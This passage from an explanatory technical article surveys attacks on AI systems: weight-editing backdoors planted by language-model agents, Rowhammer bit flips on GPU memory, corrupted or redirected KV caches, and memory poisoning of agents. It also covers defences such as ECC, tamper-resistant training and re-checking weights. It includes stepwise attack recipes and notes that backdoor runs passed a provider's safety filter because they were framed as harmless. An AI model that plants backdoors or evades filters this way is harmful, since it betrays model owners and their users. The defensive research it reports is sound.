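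Lazarus requires write access to the weights before the victim runs them, but not control over the agent's instructions, tools or machine. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access, so models developed in-house are exposed too. An intruder who already controls the victim's server could install ordinary malware instead, and editing the model would mainly make the attack harder to detect. The technique is more valuable to someone who can alter a model before many others download it.

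Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, says the research warrants preparation but its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That is a fair comment on how common such attacks are. But the lack of sightings is weak reassurance, since few organisations inspect weights, and they have no reason to start if a backdoor's trigger has not appeared.

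### Language models that edit other models

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea of Lazarus largely on its own in February 2026, when Papailiopoulos asked it whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Human researchers then spent months turning the idea into a tested method. In November 2026, two more studies examined whether a language model could do the whole job from a description of the desired result. Both build on weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model inspects and rewrites another model's weights. Takehi and colleagues had introduced this technique earlier that month as a way to improve models, such as by making a small Qwen model better at mathematics.

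Wang and colleagues gave five language models the same assignments. The editing model received the target's weights and a description of the backdoor. It had no examples from the task and got no feedback on its result. It also could not run the target or compute gradients, which training uses to decide how to adjust each weight. The three targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a larger network that classifies colour photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of an image or the word "flag" at the end of an article. An edit succeeded if the edited model assigned a triggered input from another class to the attacker's chosen class.

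| Editing model | Digits: success | Photographs: success | Photographs: accuracy without trigger | News: success | News: accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.6% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
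| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

All five succeeded on the digit network without lowering its accuracy, and Astra did so by changing six of about 235,000 weights. This was probably possible because the corners of these images are almost always black, so the weights attached to corner pixels normally have no effect, like dormant neurons. The news classifier had no such easy target, and only Astra planted a backdoor in it.

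Changing fewer weights did not always make an edit more discreet, nor did changing more always make it more effective. Of the four successful edits to the photograph network, the one by DeepSeek's model changed the fewest weights, but the edited network assigned 24.4% of ordinary images from other classes to the attacker's class, which most users would notice. Tencent's model achieved nothing in the news classifier despite changing 11.3 million weights, almost a hundred times as many as Astra.

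The percentages in the table describe one edited model per assignment. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of the attempts, so they could not estimate how often a new request would succeed or how often the editing models refuse. The target models are also tiny by current standards, and choosing one of four news categories is much simpler than writing an exact command.

*TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tried larger targets and gave the editing model more help. It used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to backdoor five vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the other two answer questions about documents. The agents could run the target model on a small set of images and submit candidate edits to a separate server that returned only overall scores. They were not allowed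 to use gradients, training or automated search. They also had to design the trigger, a pattern that changed no pixel by more than 4 brightness levels and was too faint for people to see.

The trigger made the three screening models label as "safe" between 93% and 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. Accuracy on normal images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger also worked under moderation rules that the agent had not seen while editing. It made the document models give the attacker's chosen answer, "1337", in 78% to 100% of cases.

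Most of the failures came from tall, narrow images. For one document model, the attack always worked on shop receipts less than 1.5 times as tall as they were wide, but only 55% of the time on receipts two to three times as tall as wide. When the attack failed, the model produced a garbled version of the attacker's string rather than the correct answer.

The agents solved the same problem in different ways. In ShieldGemma 2, one of the screening models, Opus changed the final layer so that it favoured "safe" whenever the trigger was present. Mythos changed the part that processes images, so that a triggered image reached the rest of the model as a blank grey picture. The unchanged weights then correctly classified the grey picture as safe. A reviewer who examined only the layers that make the final decision in Mythos's version would have found nothing wrong.

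Each attack cost less than $30 in fees for the editing model, not counting the researchers' own hardware. The completed runs on the screening models took between one and two and a half hours and changed at most 0.023% of the weights. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, in which Mythos was editing the smallest screening model. All the other runs finished, but the instructions had presented the work as harmless weight editing, so the results are weak evidence of how the filters treat an openly malicious request.

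Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors survived quantization, which they would need to do if the software company ran a 4-bit copy. The backdoor that Opus planted in ShieldGemma 2 worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits. One document model's backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but disappeared at 8. In the other cases, quantization generally disabled the backdoor but also ruined the model's normal answers, although the unedited models kept working at the same precision. Quantization is therefore a poor way to clean a suspect model, but a model that breaks when quantized is worth inspecting more closely.

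The methods in these studies reduce the skill and money needed to edit weights, but they still require access to the weights. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the editing models' skill is recent and uneven, since four of the five failed on the only language model among the targets.

### Training safeguards to survive edits

The attacks described so far harm the model's owner. Developers of open-weight models also worry about people who download a model to remove its safeguards and are entitled to edit their own copy. Small edits to the weights can remove a model's refusal training, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive attacks on the weights.

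One approach is to include the attacks in training. Let θ stand for the model's weights and A for a set of attacks, each of which turns θ into altered weights a(θ). The developer looks for the weights that minimise

max over a in A of H(a(θ)) + λ R(θ)

H measures harm, for example how often the altered model gives useful answers to dangerous questions. R measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost before any attack, and λ is the weight the developer gives to that loss. The first term is the harm after the worst attack in the set. If one version of a model scores 10 and 70 for harm after two attacks, and an equally able version scores 30 and 35, the second version does better on this objective because its worst score is 35 rather than 70.

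Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models in roughly this way in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and averaged over the sampled attacks, because finding the true worst case at every step is infeasible. They reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to how they carried out the attacks made the safeguards look much weaker.

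Comparisons of tamper resistance depend heavily on how hard the evaluator tries to break each model. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore tunes each attack separately for each model, trying many settings, such as the size of the training steps. It covers 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. The most damaging was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests wrapped in the kind of prompt people use to get around refusals. Triplet did particularly well among the defences applied after pretraining. It trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests far apart. The ranking helps in choosing between defences, but it covers only the attacks and settings that the benchmark tried.

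Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used tampering to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. They could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that these methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. They also found that the success rate of tampering attacks gave a cautious estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work. Tampering is therefore a useful test even for models whose weights stay secret, because an evaluator who can't bring out a dangerous ability by altering the weights has better grounds to expect that users can't do it with prompts.

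A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences tested for comparison. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. This is much stronger evidence of durability, and it makes sense because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, whereas a small change can switch off a refusal. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so the protection weakens once an agent can search the web.

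Filtering would not help the software company against Lazarus, because a coding agent has to know how to run commands and the backdoor only makes it run one at the wrong moment. Tamper-resistant training might make some edits harder, but there is no particular reason to expect a defence trained against hostile fine-tuning to protect against a few rewritten neurons.

Adding Lazarus to the set A would cover that attack, but the objective would still not include any attack outside A. In the earlier example, the favoured version could score 90 after a third attack outside A, and its training would have been the same. A developer has to choose A before release, while attackers can study the released model for years, using methods invented after it was trained. Weight-space programming is one such method for every model released before 2026.

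Training against every possible attack would not work either, because someone with write access could still swap in a model that never had the safeguard. Tamper resistance can therefore only make misuse harder. Its value depends on whether removing the safeguard takes more effort than getting the same ability elsewhere, for instance from an undefended model.

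## Bit flips in the memory that holds the weights

A bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, can change a weight in a running system without the write access that editing a model requires. The file on disk stays intact, so its hash still matches, but the authenticity condition fails because the weights in GPU memory are no longer the ones the company checked.

Some flips happen by accident, when memory cells are defective or worn out, or when natural radiation disturbs the charge in a healthy cell. A faulty processor can also read the right weights and miscalculate, in which case the weights are intact but faithful execution fails. Engineers call a wrong result silent data corruption when no part of the machine reports an error. The software company might notice only that its agent has started writing worse code.

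Attackers can cause similar faults deliberately. Besides Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) lists compromised firmware, malicious devices with direct access to memory, and changes to a chip's voltage or clock speed. A single induced flip may look exactly like an accidental one. But accidental flips are random, whereas an attacker can look for the few bits that matter and keep trying until one of them flips.

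### Why the position of a bit matters

The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. It stores each exponent with 15 added. A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits hold 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the sign bit instead gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.5005.

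Flipping the highest exponent bit of an ordinary FP16 weight with magnitude below 1 multiplies it by 65,536, so even 0.01 becomes about 655. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, uses eight bits for the exponent, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent, which limits how far a single bit flip can shift it. Its top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. With a scale of 0.01, a stored 50 represents 0.5. Flipping the top bit turns 50 into −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. This shift of 1.28 is the largest that one flip in the integer can cause. But the scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent can ruin every weight in the block that shares it.

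### What a few flips do to a model

Most sign flips have little effect on accuracy. Galil and colleagues tested 48 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For many of them, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But two chosen sign flips in ResNet-50, a popular classifier, reduced its accuracy by 99.8%.

Their basic method looks for large weights in the first few layers, and it needs neither data nor a test run of the model. A rough calculation shows why size matters. Training leaves a network near a point where small changes to a weight θ hardly affect its error. Near that point, changing the weight by Δ adds about ½HΔ² to the error, where H measures how steeply the error curves upwards as the weight moves. A sign flip changes the weight by 2θ, so it adds about 2Hθ². If two weights have the same H, flipping the sign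 of a weight of 0.5 adds about 100 times as much error as flipping the sign of a weight of 0.05.

Flips in early layers do more damage because every later layer works with the corrupted result. The classifier ShuffleNetV2 has its largest weights in its later layers. Five flips reduced its accuracy by 0.39% when Galil and colleagues chose the weights from the whole network, but a single flip reduced it by 93.9% when they restricted the choice to the first ten layers.

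They also tested three language models on 50 mathematics problems. Two sign flips cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy from 78% to 0%, while 27 random sign flips in its first five blocks of layers cut it only to 70%. The same method needed 14 flips to bring Qwen3-4B to 0% and 32 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 8B.

Exponent flips did even more damage. Flipping one chosen top exponent bit cut accuracy to 0% in each of the three models, and flipping a top exponent bit in a randomly chosen weight cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy to 6%. An accidental flip could therefore ruin a language model too, if it hit such a bit.

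Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, like Qwen3-Coder-Next, sends each token through only some of its weights, so most tokens never pass through an altered weight. In one test with an exponent flip, the model used the damaged part while reading the question. Its answer was gibberish from the start, even though the first several tokens of the answer had not passed through that part. Galil and colleagues suggest that the corrupted intermediate results had spread to later tokens.

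In the examples that Galil and colleagues print, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking endlessly repeated phrases such as "I am a student" after sign flips. Any user would notice this. *SilentStriker* (2025) instead looks for flips that make a language model's answers worse while its text stays fluent, so that the fault is harder to spot.

Flips can also subvert a model. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted backdoors in image classifiers with a single flip each. On average, their attack, OneFlip, succeeded in 99.6% of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.06%. A toy example shows how one flip can be enough. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for ordinary photographs, and a weight of 0.01 connects it to the class "speed limit". A flip that raises the weight to 655 has no effect while the neuron outputs 0. But if the attacker finds a faint pattern that makes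 the neuron output 1, adding that pattern to any photograph adds 655 to the score for "speed limit".

For language models, *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most 25 chosen flips can remove a model's safeguards against harmful requests.

These results describe what happens once the right bits have flipped. Galil and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the stored weights. On real memory chips, an attacker can flip only certain weak cells, and the target weight has to be stored in one of them. Li and colleagues aimed for a single flip because flipping several specific bits at once is very difficult in practice.

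### How Rowhammer works

The main memory of computers and GPUs is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every cell, typically every 32 milliseconds or less on a GPU. The cells form rows, and the rows form larger blocks called banks. Reading any cell requires activating its entire row.

Each activation slightly disturbs the cells in nearby rows and makes them lose charge faster. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the memory reads the wrong value. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so rules about which programs may write to which parts of memory don't prevent the error.

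The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite laboratory measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 computer memory, 10,000 for its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4. On the GPU they studied, a program could make up to about 500,000 activations between refreshes.

Many memory chips defend against this attack by detecting rows with unusually frequent activations and refreshing their neighbours early, a method called target row refresh. But a chip can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to keep it from tracking the ones they use.

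### GPUHammer

Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They attacked four memory banks and flipped eight bits, at least one in each bank.

The researchers placed FP16 weights so that a single flip hit a top exponent bit, and the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers fell by between 56% and 80%. Unlike Galil and colleagues, they physically induced the flips in the card's memory.

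The attack assumes that error correction is off and that the attacker and victim take turns on one GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker first looks for weak cells in their own share of the memory, then gets the victim's data placed in those cells. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn error correction on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This was sound advice at the time, because every flip found until then was a single-bit error, which error correction could repair. According to the attack's website, GPUHammer, error correction slows the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory.

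### How error correction works

Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let it correct or detect a limited number of flips. The usual kind of code corrects any single flip in a block and detects any two.

A small error-correcting code protects four data bits with three check bits. The seven positions are numbered 1 to 7, with the check bits at 1, 2 and 4. Every position number is a sum of one or more of these, for example 5 = 4 + 1. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even across all the positions whose sums include its number. If only the bit at position 5 flips, checks 4 and 1 fail, and their sum gives the position to repair.

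If positions 5 and 6 both flip, check 4 still passes because it covers both. Checks 1 and 2 fail, which wrongly indicates an error at position 3. An eighth bit, set so that the total number of 1s is even, lets the memory detect this case. A single flip would make the total odd, so failed checks with an even total indicate a double flip, which the memory reports as an error it cannot repair.

The code fails when three bits flip. If positions 4, 5 and 6 flip, the total is odd, as it would be after a single flip, and the failed checks point to position 7. The memory then flips position 7, which was correct, and reports a successful repair even though four bits are now wrong.

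NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from their experiments that each block of 128 data bits has eight check bits. By standard coding theory, though, eight check bits can guarantee correction of any single flip and detection of any double flip for at most 120 data bits. Either the real code differs from the inferred one or it fails to detect some double flips.

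### GPUThor

ECC works well against accidental flips because they are rare and mostly independent. If a block has a one-in-a-million chance of a flip in a given period, the chance of two independent flips is roughly one in a trillion. GPUThor used a more intense form of hammering, which made flips too common for this reasoning to hold. Lin and colleagues found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards. They tested four banks on each card with ECC off and counted how many 16-byte blocks contained more than one flip.

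| Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Double flips in a 16-byte block | Triple flips in a 16-byte block | Also tested with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | No |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | No |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | No |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | Yes |

The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer compares its results on the A5000 with GPUHammer's on the A6000. On the A6000, the increase is about 7,000-fold over GPUHammer and about 150-fold over GDDRHammer, the most productive earlier attack on that card.

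The double flips required little or no special targeting, since chance alone predicts nearly as many as the researchers found. If n flips land at random among N blocks, about n²/(2N) pairs will share a block. The four banks tested on the A5000 contain about 17 million blocks and had about 94,000 flips, which gives roughly 265 pairs. The researchers found 306. For the A6000, the formula gives 49, and they found 53. Because n is squared, ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many double flips.

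With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the memory detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each one stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud server down for about five and a half hours a day this way. There was also one triple flip. The card changed a fourth bit and recorded the error as corrected, as in the small example.

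Bit flips can do worse than cause crashes. Like an ordinary computer, a GPU keeps page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use, in the same memory as other data. A flip in the right entry can give an attacker's program access to these tables. The program can then rewrite them to reach any memory, including the computer's main memory. Lin and colleagues used this method to gain root privileges, or full control of the machine, from a program with no special rights.

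The triple flip served this purpose because the program kept running. The detected errors should have been harmless, but the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs, and the attack needed less than one of those milliseconds. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places. Finding usable cells took about four days on the A6000, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

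An attacker who has gained root privileges can rewrite the weights in memory precisely, for example with an edit such as Lazarus, instead of depending on lucky bit flips. They can also replace the reference monitor if it runs on the same machine. Rowhammer can therefore let someone who is only allowed to run a program change the whole system state. In the running example, a malicious bug report could start this attack by making the coding agent run hostile code, if the agent is allowed to use the GPU.

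### Which GPUs are affected, and what NVIDIA advises

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gained root privileges on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The other three cards were in cloud machines whose provider did not let customers turn ECC on. That is also worrying, because a company that rents such a server cannot follow NVIDIA's advice to use ECC. With ECC off, the attack gained root privileges on all four cards in 36 to 72 seconds.

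All four cards use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. GDDRHammer also found the RTX 3060 vulnerable, according to Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. GPUThor produced no flips on the other cards tested, including the A10 and the mobile RTX 3080, which are also Ampere cards with GDDR6, and several newer models such as the L4, L40 and RTX 4090. GPUThor leaves open whether these cards have better defences or just need a different form of the attack.

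Large data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of one another. The laboratory measurements cited in the GPUHammer paper include flips in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, but they were made with special test equipment rather than a program on a GPU. GPUThor produced no flips on an A30 with HBM2, and the GPUHammer website reports none on an A100, but these results cover only two attacks and two GPU models.

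Newer HBM3 chips have another layer of error correction inside the memory. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards that support such correction turn it on automatically. Lin and colleagues had not tested any HBM3 card, but they expect the correction to make flips harder to see. They also note that multiple flips have overcome similar protection in the main memory of ordinary computers. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it. This makes it harder to crash other customers' work but doesn't help against an undetected triple flip.

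Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026, and the company published a notice in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA also tells customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where security matters most.

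The IOMMU gives only partial protection. It blocks the demonstrated route to root privileges that used detected errors, but the route that used the triple flip worked with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues found only one such flip in their tests with ECC enabled, so an attacker would need patience and luck to repeat it on another card.

### Refreshing rows, separating customers and re-checking weights

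The most direct remedy is to refresh endangered rows before their cells lose too much charge. Target row refresh does this imperfectly because it monitors only some rows. Newer designs count the activations of every row, or have the processor's memory controller give the chip extra time for repairs when a row becomes too active. These designs address the cause and are probably the best long-term answer, but they need new hardware, and an A6000's owner cannot install it because the card's memory is soldered in place. Sims reports that manufacturers had not yet implemented the extra repair time even on ordinary processors with DDR5 memory, where it is part of the standard.

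Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents one customer from flipping bits in another's weights, the situation that GPUHammer assumes. The software company could ask for this when renting a server. A whole GPU does not protect against hostile code that the company's own agent runs. Lin and colleagues carried out their attack in such an unshared setting, with ECC on.

Operators can also watch the card's count of corrected errors, since an attack usually causes many single flips before it causes a double or triple flip that is useful to the attacker. A sudden rise is a good reason to stop the machine. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so operators have to check it often.

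Re-checking the weights in memory can catch flips that ECC misses. Signature checks at loading time can't catch later flips, so the company would hash the working copy at intervals and compare the result with the value it recorded at the start. A card that reads 800 gigabytes per second needs at least a twentieth of a second to read a 40-gigabyte model, and computing the hash takes longer. A check every minute might be practical, but a corrupted agent can run many commands in that time. The check also works only for data that should stay constant, which excludes the KV cache. An attacker who already has root privileges can make the checking program report whatever they want.

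The company could reduce the cost by protecting only the most important bits. Galil and colleagues found that guarding a small fraction of vulnerable sign bits made models much more resistant to their sign-flip attack. But for language models, this leaves the exponent bits exposed, and those were the more dangerous target in their experiments.

### Proving that a model survives a flip

Another approach is to assume that some flips will happen and try to prove that they cannot change the model's decision. In an earlier example, a neuron's output stayed at 0 as long as no weight moved by more than 0.1, but something outside the neuron had to enforce that limit. With integer weights, the number format itself limits how far one flip can move a weight.

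Suppose a neuron computes a score, and the system takes an action if the score exceeds a threshold. The weights are 8-bit integers with a scale of 0.01, and no input is larger than 1 in absolute value. For a particular input, the score is 2.0 above the threshold. One bit flip changes one weight by at most 128 × 0.01 = 1.28, so it changes the score by at most 1.28. The score stays at least 0.72 above the threshold, so no single flip in the weights can change the decision for this input.

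Two bit flips can reverse a result that has a margin of 2.0. If the top bits of two different weights flip and both changes lower the score, it can fall by 2.56. Other pairs are harmless. A top bit and a second-highest bit can together lower the score by at most 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.92, and two top-bit flips may partly cancel each other out. But a guarantee against every pair has to cover the worst one, which requires a larger margin.

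The same reasoning applies to a flip in an earlier layer. If the later layers can magnify a change at most fourfold, one flip can reduce the final margin by up to 4 × 1.28 = 5.12, so the margin must be larger than that. Flips in several layers are harder to bound, because a flip in one layer can increase the inputs to a flipped weight in a later layer. With FP16 weights, the method is practically useless even for one flip, which can change a weight from 0.5 to 32,768 and move the score by more than 32,000.

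*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates such proofs for networks with integer weights. Its tool, BFAVerifier, first calculates a range that contains every result the permitted flips could produce. If the range is too wide to be conclusive, the tool poses the question as an exact optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Solving time can grow exponentially with network size, which limits exact proofs to networks far smaller than a language model.

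Every such proof also assumes a maximum number of flips, and that number depends on the hardware. A limit of one or two can be too low even with ECC, which should repair single flips and report double ones. After a triple flip like the one on the A6000, four bits in a block are wrong. With 8-bit weights, they could be the top bits of four different weights, which would move the score in the example by up to 5.12. The proof also has to cover the scale and the threshold, which are stored in the same memory and may be floating-point numbers.

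## Corrupted caches and long-term agent memory

Unlike the weights, the KV cache and the agent's notes change legitimately at every step, so the company has no fixed original to compare them with. This is less of a problem for the cache, because the inference program can discard a suspect cache and recompute it from the weights and the text, with only small rounding differences. Recomputing takes the time that the cache was meant to save. Long-term memory can't be recreated this way, because web pages change and a model may summarise the same page differently the second time.

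### How a changed cache entry alters the output

For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token's query with each earlier token's key to calculate how much that token counts, then adds up the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. The KV cache stores the keys and values.

Suppose the newest query is (1, 0), and the cache holds two earlier tokens with keys (2, 0) and (0, 0) and values 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 2 and 0. The layer raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives proportions of 88% and 12%. The output is 0.88 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.38. If a fault changes the first key to (−2, 0), the proportions swap and the output becomes −0.38. If a fault instead flips the top exponent bit of the first value, which is stored in FP16, that value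 becomes 32,768 and the output becomes about 29,000. Neither fault changes the weights or the prompt.

In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) show that changing a key by a length ε moves an attention score by at most ε times the length of the query. In the example, the key moved by 4 and the query has length 1, so the score fell by the most this limit allows, which is 4. They also experimented on older language models by adding noise to cached keys, rotating them or setting them to zero. Results on a test of finding answers in a passage fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100.

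They also tried simple defences, such as clearing part of the cache periodically. With each defence, the two models that gave usable results kept their normal accuracy of 60%. But the attacks in this test were so mild that LLaMA-2 also scored 60% with no defence, so the results are weak evidence on whether the defences work.

### CacheTrap

*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) used a single bit flip in the cache as a backdoor trigger. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, it changes neither the weights nor the input, and the corrupted values are temporary. An investigator who later hashed the weights and read the logged prompt would find nothing wrong.

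The attacker doesn't know what the victim will ask, so they need a position in the cache that works for almost any request. They search for it on their own copy of the model:

1. Choose the layers that most change the spread of the activations passing through them, since these tend to magnify disturbances.
2. In those layers, take the value vector of the last input token, which reflects most of the context and directly affects the next token. Rank its components by their typical size.
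3. Flip a bit in each of the top-ranked components in turn, and keep the position that most often produces the desired answer.

The search needs no gradients and only 50 sample questions, which Al Nahian and colleagues took from a different dataset than the victim's. They tested five models of roughly 3 to 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned to classify text from five datasets. In each of the 105 combinations of model and target class, the flip produced the attacker's answer at least 93.8% of the time, and usually 100%. Three of the datasets consist of science questions much like the samples. The attack's success on the other two, which cover sentiment and types of factual question, is better evidence that one position works for many tasks.

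Each answer was a single class label, so one corrupted step could decide it. Making a coding agent write a particular command would be harder, because it writes hundreds of tokens. The researchers made these flips in software. In a separate experiment, they hammered an A6000 and got a repeatable flip, but not in the cache of a running model. A real attack would have to hit the right cell after the model read the prompt and before it answered. Having several targets makes this easier, and for one model and class, they found 17 positions that each worked at least 99% of the time.

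### Shared and redirected caches

vLLM, a widely used inference program, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and never rewrites a full block. However, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, point out that this is only a convention, since the GPU memory remains writable. A full block therefore does have a fixed original, and an operator could in principle hash its contents and check them before each use. vLLM already computes a hash for each full block, but from the tokens rather than the stored keys and values, so it would not reveal a flip.

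Such a flip does more harm when requests share a cache. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), all requests that begin with the same text read the same physical copy of that text's cache. If the software company's agent starts every session with the same instructions, one flip in that copy could affect every session until vLLM discards the corrupted block.

vLLM also keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, changed one entry so that a user's request read another user's block. Every stored key and value was correct, but the model used the wrong ones. In one example, a patient reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The redirected model read a milder complaint from the attacker's request and suggested that food and stress might explain the pain. Over 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2%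 and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question, depending on the model tested and the model that judged the answers.

The researchers also induced the fault physically, using Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory. The entry changed as planned in 70 of 142 attempts. However, they paused vLLM while hammering and used a kernel module, which an ordinary attacker could not install, to place the table on a weak cell. Without the module, they placed the table successfully in 36 of 302 attempts.

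The remedy is to keep a second record of the assigned blocks and compare the table with it before each use. The developers of vLLM and of a related program, Sonar, wrote patches that do this. The patches rejected every corruption tested, but how much they reduce speed is unstated. Even constantly changing state can therefore have a reference copy, provided that the program making the legitimate changes records each one twice. The patches protect only the table, so they would not stop CacheTrap. Giving each customer a separate copy of the inference program also prevents redirection between customers, but customers then cannot share cached text or have their requests processed together.

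A cache can carry an attacker's influence without any fault. *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that reuse a passage's cache wherever the passage appears. The cached keys and values also depend on the text that came before the passage when the model first processed it. An attacker can therefore submit their own text followed by a common, harmless passage. When a later user's prompt contains that passage, the model reuses a cache shaped by the attacker's text, even though that text is not in the prompt. vLLM's ordinary scheme avoids this because it reuses a cached block only if all the preceding text matches too.

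### From prompt injection to memory poisoning

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads as data, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The direct effect normally ends with the session. In memory poisoning, the agent stores something from the attacker's text and acts on it in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the false preference might leak every future invoice. The malicious email would not appear in the inputs to those later sessions.

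A poisoning attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false information, retrieves it later and acts on it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous step has succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

AgentPoison (2024) showed that a malicious entry in long-term memory could take over an agent's actions, but the attacker had to write to the memory store directly. With MINJA (2025), the attacker only had to talk to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes MINJA as using careful prompt injection to trick the agent into carrying out a malicious plan and then saving it. More recent attacks don't require the attacker to talk to the agent.

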